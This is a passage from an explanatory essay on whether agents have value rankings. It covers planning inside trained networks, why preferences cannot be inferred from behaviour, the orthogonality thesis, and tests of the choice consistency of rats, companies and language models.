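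Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in the world must also have learned what causes what. This fits the experiments in which rats needed to predict outcomes only once something had changed. But both theorems are about how well an agent can act on a ranking, and an agent could have a ranking and still act on it badly.

### Planning inside networks trained without a model

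Programs such as AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, do well in complicated games although nobody built a search into them. In the discussion of Demski's post, one researcher thought it unlikely but possible that these programs had learned to search internally. To find out, researchers have to look inside the neural network that chooses the program's moves.

Finding that a network represents its surroundings doesn't show that it plans. Kenneth Li and colleagues reported in 2022 that a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello represented the state of the board. Richens and colleagues distinguish this from a world model, which in their sense must predict how the state will change. Planning also requires that these predictions help determine what the network does.

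Thomas Bush and colleagues found evidence of this in *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* (2025). They studied a network that had learned the puzzle game Sokoban by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game or a planning procedure. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

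Bush and colleagues used simple statistical tests to read the network's plans from its internal activity. The activity indicated the directions in which the network would later move and push boxes, and the researchers could watch a plan form. When they changed the activity to represent a different plan, the network's behaviour changed. Nobody has yet shown this for the sweeps of activity in a rat's hippocampus. The plans appeared at about the stage of training when the network began to do better with extra time to compute, which is another sign of planning.

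A network could form a plan without evaluating any alternatives. *Interpreting learned search* (Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025) goes further by describing how a Sokoban network arrives at its plans. The network extends possible paths forwards and backwards, using connections that encode how a move changes a position. Stronger activity along a path works like a higher value, which helps to determine which branch survives and when the network switches to another path. The network therefore compares possible courses of action by predicting where they lead, although its designers never programmed it to do so. Unlike textbook search, it handles each box separately instead of representing complete future positions.

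In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a related finding about a language model writing rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented words that could end it, such as "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". It evidently had more than one ending available and wrote the line to fit the one it used. But representing two candidate words is much less than representing two alternative courses of events, and the choice of word might depend only on which is represented more strongly, as with Hobbes's appetites.

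The Sokoban networks come closer to comparing futures as the five-step argument describes, but they judge each path by whether it serves a single aim that training has already given them, getting the boxes onto the marked squares. To test whether comparing futures can produce a ranking of values, researchers could train a network with two aims that sometimes conflict, then disrupt its planning and see whether it still puts the same aim first.

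## Whether values can be separated from beliefs and reasoning

The researchers who studied the Sokoban networks knew what aim the training had rewarded, so they could treat everything else they found as planning. Nobody knows a rat's aims in advance, yet much of the case against the foresight argument assumes that a rat's ranking of food and water is separate from its method of choosing an arm, so that foresight can apply a ranking without creating it. If values and reasoning can't be separated, that part of the case fails, and a ranking might consist partly of reasoning.

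Separability is the claim that an agent's values can be identified or changed independently of its beliefs and reasoning. An observer may be unable to distinguish an agent's values from its reasoning by watching its behaviour, but this does not show that the two are not separate within the agent. For example, a spy might keep her aims in one notebook and her information in another, and someone who only watched her walk to the station would not know what was in either.

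### What behaviour leaves open

Suppose a hungry and thirsty rat always turns left, towards food, rather than right, towards water. The natural explanation is that it wants food more than water and knows how to get it. But it might want water more and be so bad at choosing that it always takes the option it wants less, or it might want nothing and turn left regardless.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't decide between such explanations. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. A policy, π, fixes what the agent does in every situation. The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its biases. An explanation fits the agent's behaviour if:

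p(R) = π

The proof assumes that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so watching the agent for longer would not help. Any policy is compatible with every reward function, because one can define a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward is.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to help the agent get what it values. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the helper does, its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward function consistent with everything the agent has done.

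Scientists often deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Follows the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
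| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent actually does, 0 for anything else |

These explanations are short because each contains little more than the policy. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy. If the shortest program for the rat's policy takes 10,000 bits and the extra code takes 50, an absurd explanation takes 10,050 bits, and a sensible one can't be much shorter than 10,000.

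Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't reliably separate a sensible explanation from its opposite. If an observer reverses the sign of every reward and also reverses how the planner responds to rewards, the new explanation fits the same behaviour and is almost as simple. For example, a rat that hates food and pursues what it hates would behave the same way as a rat that likes food and pursues what it likes.

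The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number, are short, as they are in ordinary languages. They also argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations of human behaviour are longer than absurd ones. A sensible explanation must state the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People disagree about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument, so the standard for a sensible explanation doesn't seem to come from the behaviour.

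One could reply that saying a rat hates food and always pursues what it hates is just a perverse way of saying it likes food. That seems right, because a tendency to pursue something is part of valuing it, but the reply relies on an assumption about what valuing is. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and they conclude that people who agree about what others want must share some of them.

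The reply also doesn't settle harder cases. An overtrained rat that presses a lever for a pellet it would refuse to eat might value pressing, or it might have a habit that no longer serves its values. Psychologists who use devaluation tests treat the refusal as the better guide to what the rat wants. This is sensible, but the rat's behaviour alone is consistent with both explanations. Recordings from the rat's brain could rule out some planners, but researchers would still have to decide which signals count as values.

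### Trading beliefs against values

An agent's choices may not show what it believes and what it values, even to an observer who knows that it reasons well. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two billionaires, April and Autumn, who are deciding whether to fund AI safety research. Both used to think that the research had a 0.001% chance of working and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives, so its expected value was 100,000 lives. April now thinks the chance is 10%. Autumn still thinks it is 0.001%, but a moral argument about future generations has convinced her that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Each now puts the expected value at 1 billion lives, and both fund the research. An observer can't tell from their donations that April changed a belief and Autumn changed a value.

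Changing beliefs and values together can also leave a choice between several options as it was. Suppose a woman thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, and has to decide whether to take an umbrella:

| | Utility in rain | Utility if dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 8 | 4 |

She takes the umbrella. If we double the weight she gives to rain, its probability becomes 2/3. If we also halve the utility of everything that happens in rain, the umbrella is worth 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 4 = 10/3, and going without is worth 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 8 = 8/3. Both values have fallen by a third, so she still takes the umbrella. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor describes the general method of multiplying the weight of some states of the world by a number and dividing the utilities in those states by the same number.

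This works only if utility can depend on the state of the world as well as on what the woman gets. Suppose she chooses between a bet that pays £10 if it rains and one that pays £10 if it stays dry. If £10 is worth the same to her in any weather, she will prefer the bet she thinks she is more likely to win. Savage's theorem uses this kind of choice to find a person's probabilities. But if money is worth half as much to her in the rain, she will be indifferent between the bets when she thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather. An observer who doesn't know that she values money less in the rain will conclude that she thinks the two are equally likely.

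New evidence might seem to reveal when someone has changed a probability and adjusted a value to compensate. A commenter on *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* imagines a start-up founder who has a 10% chance of making $9 billion but finds it more comforting to believe in a 90% chance of making $1 billion. The expected profit is $0.9 billion either way. The founder then receives evidence that is twice as likely if the company will succeed as if it will fail, which raises the true probability to about 18% and the comforting one to about 95%. The expected profit is now $1.64 billion on the true figures, and the founder would have to believe in a 164% chance of making $1 billion to match it.

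But the founder has adjusted only the prize's utility. In the umbrella example, the utility of every option in the rain changes, and the exchange still holds after new evidence. If the woman hears a forecast that is twice as likely before rain as before dry weather, the umbrella becomes twice as good as going without under both sets of numbers.

An observer could detect the exchange by asking her which news she would rather hear. Originally, she would rather learn that she has her umbrella in the rain (6) than that she has it in dry weather (4). After the exchange, she would rather learn that she has it in dry weather (4) than in the rain (3). The decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker includes such preferences because it ranks all events, not only the options a person can choose.

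Different combinations of probabilities and values can produce the same complete ranking of events. Abram Demski, who credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant, explains this geometrically. He draws an event with probability P and value V as an arrow that goes P units across and P × V units up, so better events have steeper arrows. Rotating all the arrows together, within limits, changes the probabilities and values but keeps the events in the same order. Stretching or slanting the whole diagram can do the same.

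For example, suppose the woman is equally likely to take her umbrella or leave it, whatever the weather. One such change replaces each probability with P × (1 + V) ÷ 5.5 and each value with V ÷ (1 + V):

| Event | Old probability | Old value | New probability | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella in rain | 0.25 | 6 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| Umbrella in dry weather | 0.25 | 4 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| No umbrella in rain | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
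| No umbrella in dry weather | 0.25 | 8 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Umbrella, any weather | 0.50 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| No umbrella, any weather | 0.50 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The events stay in the same order, but her beliefs look quite different. In the first set of beliefs, rain has a 50% chance whether or not she takes the umbrella. In the second, it has a 58% chance if she takes the umbrella and a 10% chance if she doesn't, as if leaving it at home were a sign of good weather. Her ranking of events can't show which set of beliefs she has, and could do so only if some events were arbitrarily good and others arbitrarily bad.

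Demski thinks this suggests that probability and utility are meaningless in isolation, but the mathematics doesn't show that. A person may keep beliefs and values separate even if an observer can't tell them apart by looking at the person's choices. April and Autumn make the same donations, but the story makes sense only because something different happened in each of their minds. Someone could look for that difference by asking them why they changed their plans, or by seeing which of them changed their mind after a discouraging report on the research.

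### Values in the way people divide their options

Aronowitz offers an argument about the agent itself, using the example of Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks or feels that it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy. But when she plans her lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, while someone else might ask whether to have something spicy. The question she asks affects what she eats.

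Meat and dairy are part of Masha's state space, the way she divides the world and her options into the units she chooses between. Aronowitz argues that some of a person's values are in her state space and not only in what she finds rewarding. This isn't true of every agent. Engineers might give a robot that walks through hedge mazes a simple floor plan, while a robot that trims the hedges would need a map that also includes their height. An observer could guess each robot's job from its map, but only because the engineers chose the map to suit the job.

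People's divisions have other sources. In one experiment, French and German speakers watched films and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French speakers, whose language tends to use a new verb when someone moving changes direction, were more likely to press it when someone turned. People also tend to treat going indoors as the start of a new event. Masha's division of foods comes from a religion she has left. Aronowitz concludes that valuing consists partly in such divisions, because they don't follow from what a person currently finds rewarding and have causes that make sense. On this view, Masha is ambivalent about her old religion.

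The experiments support the claim that people's divisions don't simply follow from their current goals. They give less support to the claim that the divisions are values, since someone who notices every turn in a film may not care about them. It would help to know how Masha reacts when a friend hands her a cheeseburger. If she eats it without hesitating, her question about lunch looks like a leftover habit. If she hesitates, it is more plausible that she still values the rule, but the hesitation is evidence separate from her question.

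Aronowitz has a stronger case when a division makes someone overlook what he claims to care about. Hamza wants to protect birds, and he knows that they are less likely to hit windows with a visible coating. But when he buys windows, he considers only whether to get single or double glazing. Part of caring about something is noticing what affects it, so if Hamza regularly overlooks birds, he seems to care about them less than he says. On the usual view, he cares fully about birds but plans badly.

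People can also learn what they want by dividing an option more finely. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) gives the example of an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. At first, each thinks that sharing it would be no better than fighting over it. Then they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds, to grow more trees, and the baker mainly wants the rind, for pastries. They can both do better if the arborist takes the fruit and the baker takes the rind.

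The mathematics is simple for one person. Suppose fighting is worth 5 to the arborist, and sharing is equally likely to get her the fruit (worth 8) or the rind (worth 2), so it is also worth 5 on average. Once she distinguishes the fruit from the rind, she can ask for the fruit and get 8. London and Mohseni prove that refining one's values in this way has a positive expected benefit under quite general conditions.

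The arborist may not have refined her values, because she may always have wanted the seeds and just not thought about how to divide an orange. London and Mohseni deny that refining values is only a matter of gaining information. They point out that extra information can hurt the players in a game, whereas clarifying their values tends to help both players. But their model assumes that the arborist has a complete ranking of all the finer possibilities from the start, which she then uncovers. In Dewey's account of deliberation, by contrast, imagining an action can change what a person wants.

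Phil Goetz, who has written about whether AI systems could preserve human values, goes further than Aronowitz. He holds that a value consists of knowledge, algorithms and environment, and that changing any of them changes the value. According to one disputed theory, a moth steers by keeping the moon at a constant angle, and circles a lamp because it keeps the lamp at a constant angle too. Goetz thinks there is no clear answer to whether the moth believes the lamp is the moon, prefers to fly at that angle or merely has a reflex.

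Goetz also tells the story of a psychology professor whose students looked interested when he walked to the left of the room and bored when he walked to the right. By the end of the term he was giving his whole lecture from the front left corner, and was surprised when the students asked him why. Goetz says there is no right answer to whether the professor had a bias towards the left or a preference for attentive students.

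The students could have tried to find out by looking interested when he moved to the right. If he had soon followed their attention, he probably preferred attentive students, but if he had stayed on the left, standing there had probably become a habit. Goetz could answer that the students would have changed his environment and therefore his value. But then a rat would acquire a new value each time an experimenter moved its food, which would make it hard to explain why the rat looks for food in one maze after another. Damage to the insular cortex also seems to make rats forget what an absent food is worth while leaving them able to learn to press a lever for it, so their brains evidently keep some values partly separate from other knowledge.

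### Hume and the idea that desires are beliefs

David Hume thought that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. On this view, believing that it is raining makes someone take an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry. If Hume was wrong and believing that something is good can be enough to make a person want it, then reasoning about what is good could change that person's values directly.

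The philosopher David Lewis examined a precise version of this idea in 1988. According to the thesis of desire as belief, a rational person desires something exactly as strongly as she believes that it would be good:

desirability of A = probability that A would be good

Lewis argued that nobody could follow this rule while also revising her beliefs rationally. He assumed that learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. If that assumption and the thesis are both correct, learning that A is true can't change the probability that A would be good.

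Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that a friend will come to dinner and, independently, a 50% chance that it would be good if he did. She then learns that at least one of these is true, which leaves three equally likely possibilities. His coming would be good in two of them, so the probability that it would be good is now 2/3. But he comes in only two of the three, and his coming would be good in one of those. If she learned that he was coming, the probability that it would be good would therefore fall to 1/2. Lewis's assumption and the thesis together rule out this change.

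Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson reply in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) that Lewis's assumption is false in Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis was using. In that theory, an event's desirability is usually interpreted as how welcome the news of it would be. Someone who is almost certain that she will survive the day would not be very excited to hear that she will. As an event becomes more certain, its desirability approaches that of no news at all, so learning that A is true usually does change how desirable A is, and Lewis's argument fails.

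Bradley and Stefánsson reject the simple thesis for a different reason. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen off a boat and may drown. Their companions are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, so the thesis gives saving her a desirability close to 1. Saving both seems about twice as desirable, but the thesis cannot give it a desirability close to 2, because probabilities cannot exceed 1.

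They defend a version by the philosopher John Broome in which goodness comes in degrees. An event's desirability is the probability-weighted average of how good the world would be if the event happened. For instance, if saving Ann would lead to a world that is equally likely to be good to degree 4 or 6, saving her has a desirability of 5. If saving both friends would lead to a world that is equally likely to be good to degree 8 or 12, saving both has a desirability of 10.

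Broome's version doesn't show whether values are separate from beliefs, because Hume's followers and their opponents can both accept its equation. Hume's followers can say that a person's desires determine which worlds count as better, while their opponents can say that her beliefs do. Bradley and Stefánsson also point out that even the simple thesis says only that a rational person's desires match certain beliefs, which could be true even if the desires and beliefs were different states of mind.

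### Orthogonality and obliqueness

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) applies a similar separation to artificial minds. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A highly intelligent machine might therefore have counting the grains of sand on an island as its only final goal.

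Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume's theory, because even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire could override them. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form says that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be any more complicated than its goal requires. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who offer people a fortune for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make many paperclips. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way, so it would not need a defect to keep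 wanting them.

This is a good argument that such an agent is possible, but it gives little indication of which goals intelligent agents are likely to have. *a tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* similarly argues that the usual arguments for orthogonality show at most that almost any combination of intelligence and motivation is possible.

Taylor accepts that intelligent agents need not all arrive at the same goals, but rejects the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. Her obliqueness thesis holds that becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's values without determining what they will be. She also denies that agents divide neatly into beliefs that improve with reasoning and values that reasoning doesn't change. She admits that none of her several arguments is mathematically rigorous.

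One argument is that simple agents can't calculate expected utilities in a complicated world, so their values are unlikely to have the form of a utility function. More intelligent agents should have more consistent preferences, partly because inconsistent ones can cost them money. This is plausible, but it concerns the form of an agent's values more than their content. An agent that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples can be equally consistent.

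Taylor also argues from the way probabilities and utilities can be exchanged. An observer may be able to describe the same behaviour by moving complexity from an agent's beliefs to its values. If so, and if beliefs depend on intelligence, it would be surprising if values didn't depend on it too. She considers this one of her weaker arguments. An observer's freedom to describe an agent in different ways doesn't show how reasoning changes the agent.

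She makes a better case when she considers how learning changes the concepts people use to express their values. Suppose a man wants to preserve his family's bloodline, and then learns that blood doesn't carry inheritance and that each of his children gets only half of his genes. He might decide to care about genes, about the family name or about raising children in a certain way. A defender of orthogonality can say that he always cared about one of these and has merely learned how to get it. But his old value may have been too vague to favour any of them. If so, what he learned forced him to choose a new value but didn't determine which one. People may also revise their values when they notice that two cases they treat differently are alike.

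Taylor's most technical argument uses logical induction, a procedure that estimates the probability of unproved mathematical statements by having computer programs bet on them, as in a market. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, so they resemble values in that no proof will settle them. The procedure still revises their probabilities as it works out how they fit with other statements. If a designer added symbols for the value of different outcomes, the procedure would tend to revise its estimates of those too. So at least one method of reasoning doesn't keep something like values fixed. But a designer might still be able to build an agent that stores its values separately and uses such a procedure only for its beliefs.

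Other critics of orthogonality think that moral understanding may grow along with intelligence. The philosopher Peter Railton cites evidence that psychopaths have other cognitive deficits. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, answers that an agent could fully understand what morality requires and still not care. Dung also points out that reinforcement learning can train AI systems to pursue almost any reward, including points for going in circles in a video game. However, the reward is part of the training process, and the trained system need not store it separately from what it has learned. Dung leaves open whether every reward could train a system to have a wide range of practical abilities, and allows that orthogonality might hold for AI systems but not for people.

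### Ideal agents and limited ones

Yudkowsky also appeals to mathematical descriptions of agents with unlimited computing power. Such an agent predicts the results of every possible plan, scores them by how well they meet its goal, and chooses the plan with the highest score. Its designer could replace the goal without changing any of the predictions, so its values are completely separate from its beliefs.

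Heylighen (2026) objects in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that no real mind could work like this. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each turn and 60 turns has around 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Real minds have to ignore nearly all of their possibilities. Heylighen argues that values make this possible by determining what is relevant before reasoning begins, as when a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry. Language models learn similar filters from human writing, so they absorb human values along with human knowledge. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them.

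The calculation shows that limited agents need shortcuts, but the same shortcuts can often serve different goals. A chess player who wanted to lose could use her knowledge of good moves to avoid them. A language model trained on many crime novels can use the same knowledge to write the detective's plan or the murderer's. So a limited agent's knowledge has to be organised around some goals, but these can differ from the goals it is currently pursuing.

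Aronowitz's argument is also about limited agents. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of an option doesn't depend on how a person divides it up, so an ideal agent's preferences wouldn't depend on its state space. Taylor's arguments from changing concepts and logical induction apply to agents that still have something to work out. The exchange between probabilities and utilities, however, fits ideal agents best, because it assumes perfectly consistent preferences over all events. An ideal agent could therefore keep its values entirely separate from its beliefs, and an observer who saw only its preferences might still be unable to tell its values from its beliefs.

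Limited agents differ in how separate they keep their values from their beliefs. When a rat relies on stored values, the value it has stored for the left arm of a maze, say 7, combines how good food is with how often the rat has found food there. An experimenter can't change one part of that number without affecting the other. A rat that predicts outcomes represents the two separately, so a drink in its home cage can change how much it values water without changing where it expects to find it.

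Foresight therefore makes it easier to separate what a rat wants from what it believes. But even a rat that relies on stored values has a reward signal that puts food above water before the rat knows anything about the maze. This counts against the claim, which a defender of the foresight argument might make, that only a rat with foresight has values of its own to rank.

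## When to attribute preferences to animals, organisations and AI systems

Whether the rat's reward signal amounts to a preference depends on what a preference requires. By a behavioural standard, an agent has whatever preferences fit its choices well enough. By a mechanistic standard, something inside the agent must represent values or outcomes and help produce its choices. By a reflective standard, the agent must also be able to assess its own values. The choice matters for the foresight argument because the reflective standard excludes most of the animals that looked like counterexamples, while the behavioural standard may count thermostats as having preferences.

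### Preferences as patterns in choice

Revealed preference theory is economists' version of the behavioural standard, and grew out of Samuelson's proposal to define preferences by choices. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends this view partly because it applies widely. People choose from habit, impulse, a sense of duty or careful calculation, and psychologists disagree about how these work. The theory describes all such choices in the same terms, provided they are consistent. Researchers have also applied it to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from people's.

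An observer can infer a preference from a choice only after deciding what the options were. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, repeats Thoma's example of Sam, who mistakes wasabi for avocado cream and eats a whole spoonful. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict Sam's later choices badly. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, therefore accepts a "limited mentalism" about options. The observer's description of the options has to fit what the agent believes about its actions and their consequences, and include any feature the agent perceives that would change its choice.

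Suppose someone swaps the food and the water overnight, and the rat turns left and finds water. If the rat expected food, its choice is evidence that it prefers food. If it relied on stored values, it had no particular expectation, and the observer can say only that it prefers left to right. So even on the behavioural standard, inferring a preference between outcomes from a choice between actions requires assuming something about what the agent expects. This gives some support to step 4 of the foresight argument. However, a rat that can see a bowl of food and a bowl of water in front of it needs no foresight to reveal a preference.

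Beck objects that Thoma's concession brings back facts about what motivates people, which revealed preference theory was supposed to leave out. The description of a choice should include the caffeine in a drink but usually not the colour of the mug, because people care about caffeine and not about mugs. Thoma could answer that an observer can discover this without any theory of people's minds, by changing the mug and the caffeine and watching what people choose. But even if the observer learns it this way, Beck seems right that it is information about what motivates people.

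Thoma and Beck also disagree about a woman who drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before an important meeting. Her choices are consistent only if the observer describes the options in detail, for instance as "coffee on a day without an important meeting". Thoma doubts that people form such detailed preferences before they choose, and concludes that the preferences in decision theory are only descriptions of behaviour. Beck replies that the woman's preference could be the whole mechanism that leads her to choose coffee on some days and tea on others, whether or not she is aware of it. Someone who saw her only on ordinary days could explain every choice they saw by saying that she always prefers coffee, but her choice of tea before the next important meeting would show that this explanation was wrong.

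Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, also argue that preferences are real states. They compare preferences to electrons, which physicists believe in without observing directly. If preferences are only patterns in choice, it is hard to see how they could explain choices. Saying that the woman chose coffee because she preferred it would mean that she chose coffee because she chose it.

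### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) holds that anything really has beliefs and desires if an observer can predict its behaviour reliably and in abundance by adopting what he calls the intentional stance. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. An observer can also predict behaviour from a thing's physical make-up, or from what it is designed to do, as when someone looks at an alarm clock to see when it will ring.

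Dennett argues that this view gives us no reason to say a lectern wants to stay where it is, because everyone already knew it would stay put and treating it as an agent doesn't help us predict anything more. Treating a chess program as an agent does help. The program may have dozens of legal moves, but an observer who assumes that it wants to win can often narrow them down to about half a dozen.

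The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested a harder case, in which brilliant Martians can predict every human movement from physics alone. They would no more need to attribute beliefs to people than an engineer needs to attribute them to a thermostat. Dennett thinks the Martians would still miss something real. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, without noticing that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective fact.

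The intentional stance also excludes the rat that hates food and always pursues what it hates, because observers who take the stance attribute the desires a creature ought to have. Armstrong and Mindermann think nobody can avoid this kind of normative assumption. Dennett accepts that the stance does not settle some cases. If a man is deceiving himself, two accounts of his beliefs may predict his behaviour equally well, and then there is no further fact about which is correct.

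Dennett is willing to grant a thermostat a few beliefs and desires, but he says they have little content. A simple thermostat has no concept of heat, and the same device could control the water level in a tank. Engineers could add a camera that recognises shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to expect cold weather in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything except heating a room, and eventually it makes sense to say that the device has beliefs about heat. A simple thermostat's parts could not produce all this behaviour, so Dennett's standard ends up requiring a good deal of internal organisation.

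*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a further test, called the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many signals, and probably no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers all these cases and nothing else. Saying that the animal wants food gives them a common explanation. A single mechanism explains everything a simple thermostat does, so saying that it wants the room to be warm adds nothing.

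### Five cases

The verdict on a case can change with the standard:

| | Preferences fit its behaviour | It represents values or outcomes | It assesses its own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, but they add little | At most a target | No |
| Slime mould | Roughly | Little evidence | No |
| Rat | Yes | Yes | No evidence |
| Company | Sometimes | Partly, in rules and budgets | Disputed |
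| Language model | Yes, in many tests | Some evidence | Disputed |

A thermostat's setting arguably represents a target temperature. But nothing in the device represents pipes or fuel, even if a frost setting makes it use fuel to protect the pipes. Its designers ranked protecting the pipes above saving fuel, and the thermostat implements their ranking.

A slime mould chooses between foods consistently enough for an observer to assign it rough preferences, although adding a third food can change them. It may meet the unity condition no better than the thermostat does if a simple tendency to move towards some chemicals explains most of its choices. The mechanistic verdict could change if biologists found a state inside the mould that records how good a food was and affects where the mould goes next.

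The rat meets both of the less demanding standards. It can satisfy Heyes and Dickinson's strict criteria for goal-directed action, and it passes Spurrett's more modest test of representing expected values. Spurrett adds that a creature's preferences may cover only part of its life. A rat might rank foods by their value but switch between feeding and sleeping without ranking food against sleep. It fails only the reflective standard, since nothing suggests that it considers whether it ought to care so much about food.

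Companies are harder to judge because they consist of people who have preferences of their own. Suppose an airline cancels flights whenever forecasters predict ice, even though cancellations are expensive. A competitor can predict the airline's behaviour by assuming that it puts safety before profit. Thoma's point about options also applies to companies. If nobody at the airline has heard of a cheaper fuel supplier, the airline's purchases don't show that it prefers the more expensive one.

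A company can also fail the behavioural standard when everyone in it passes. Imagine that three directors decide by majority vote whether to expand, pay off debt or pay a dividend:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Expand | Debt | Dividend |
| Ben | Debt | Dividend | Expand |
| Cara | Dividend | Expand | Debt |

Ana and Cara would rather expand than pay off debt, Ana and Ben would rather pay off debt than pay a dividend, and Ben and Cara would rather pay a dividend than expand. Each director ranks the three options consistently, but the company's preferences form a cycle.

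An airline's manual might say that safety comes before punctuality. On the mechanistic standard, that ranking is the airline's only if it affects what the staff do. One could test this by changing the manual. If pilots carried on as before because their bonuses depended on punctuality, the pay scheme would be a better guide to the airline's values than the manual.

A board can also review the company's priorities and change them, which looks like reflection. *Persons, Agents and Wantons* defends the view that any competent group agent is a wanton, which implies that such a review isn't enough for the company itself to count as reflecting. Whether it does may depend on why the priorities changed. If the directors brought in their own opinions, they did the assessing. If the company's procedures required a review after an accident, and the result was one that no director had favoured beforehand,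 there is a better case for saying that the company assessed its own values.

### Orderly choices in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' choices fit a single ranking. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and told them to answer with only "A" or "B". In most experiments, they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options and combined the answers, so a model that always said "A" would count as indifferent.

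The researchers then looked for numbers that would explain the answers. They assumed that an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around an average, μ, with a variance of σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 1 and a pet parrot has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The expression in brackets is 1 ÷ √1 = 1, so the model should choose the kayak about 84% of the time.

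This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had clearer preferences and fewer circular ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences. Random answers would produce them in a quarter of sets, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. By this measure, the models' choices were more consistent than those of the honeybees and gray jays, though the models were choosing between descriptions and the animals were choosing between real rewards.

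Capable models also came closer to obeying the expected utility formula, even when the question didn't state the probabilities. For example, the value they gave to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average value they gave to victories by the individual candidates. The models may have considered who might win, but a model with a general attitude to Democrats, and similar attitudes to each candidate, could give much the same answers without considering any particular candidate.

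Mazeika and colleagues also looked for a means-end hierarchy. They designed 20 scenarios in which each of two starting situations could lead to a good or a bad result. If the good result is worth 10 and the bad one 0, a situation that leads to the good result 70% of the time should be worth 7, and one that leads to it 20% of the time should be worth 2. The larger the model, the better its values fitted this pattern. The fit was much worse when the researchers calculated it with unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

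The researchers take this as evidence that models value some things as means to other things. It could also show that the models have learned from human writing that hard work and promotions are both good. An outcome-devaluation test would help decide between these explanations. If a model learned that a promotion would bring misery, and then valued the hard work that leads to it less, the value it places on hard work would depend on what the work brings about.

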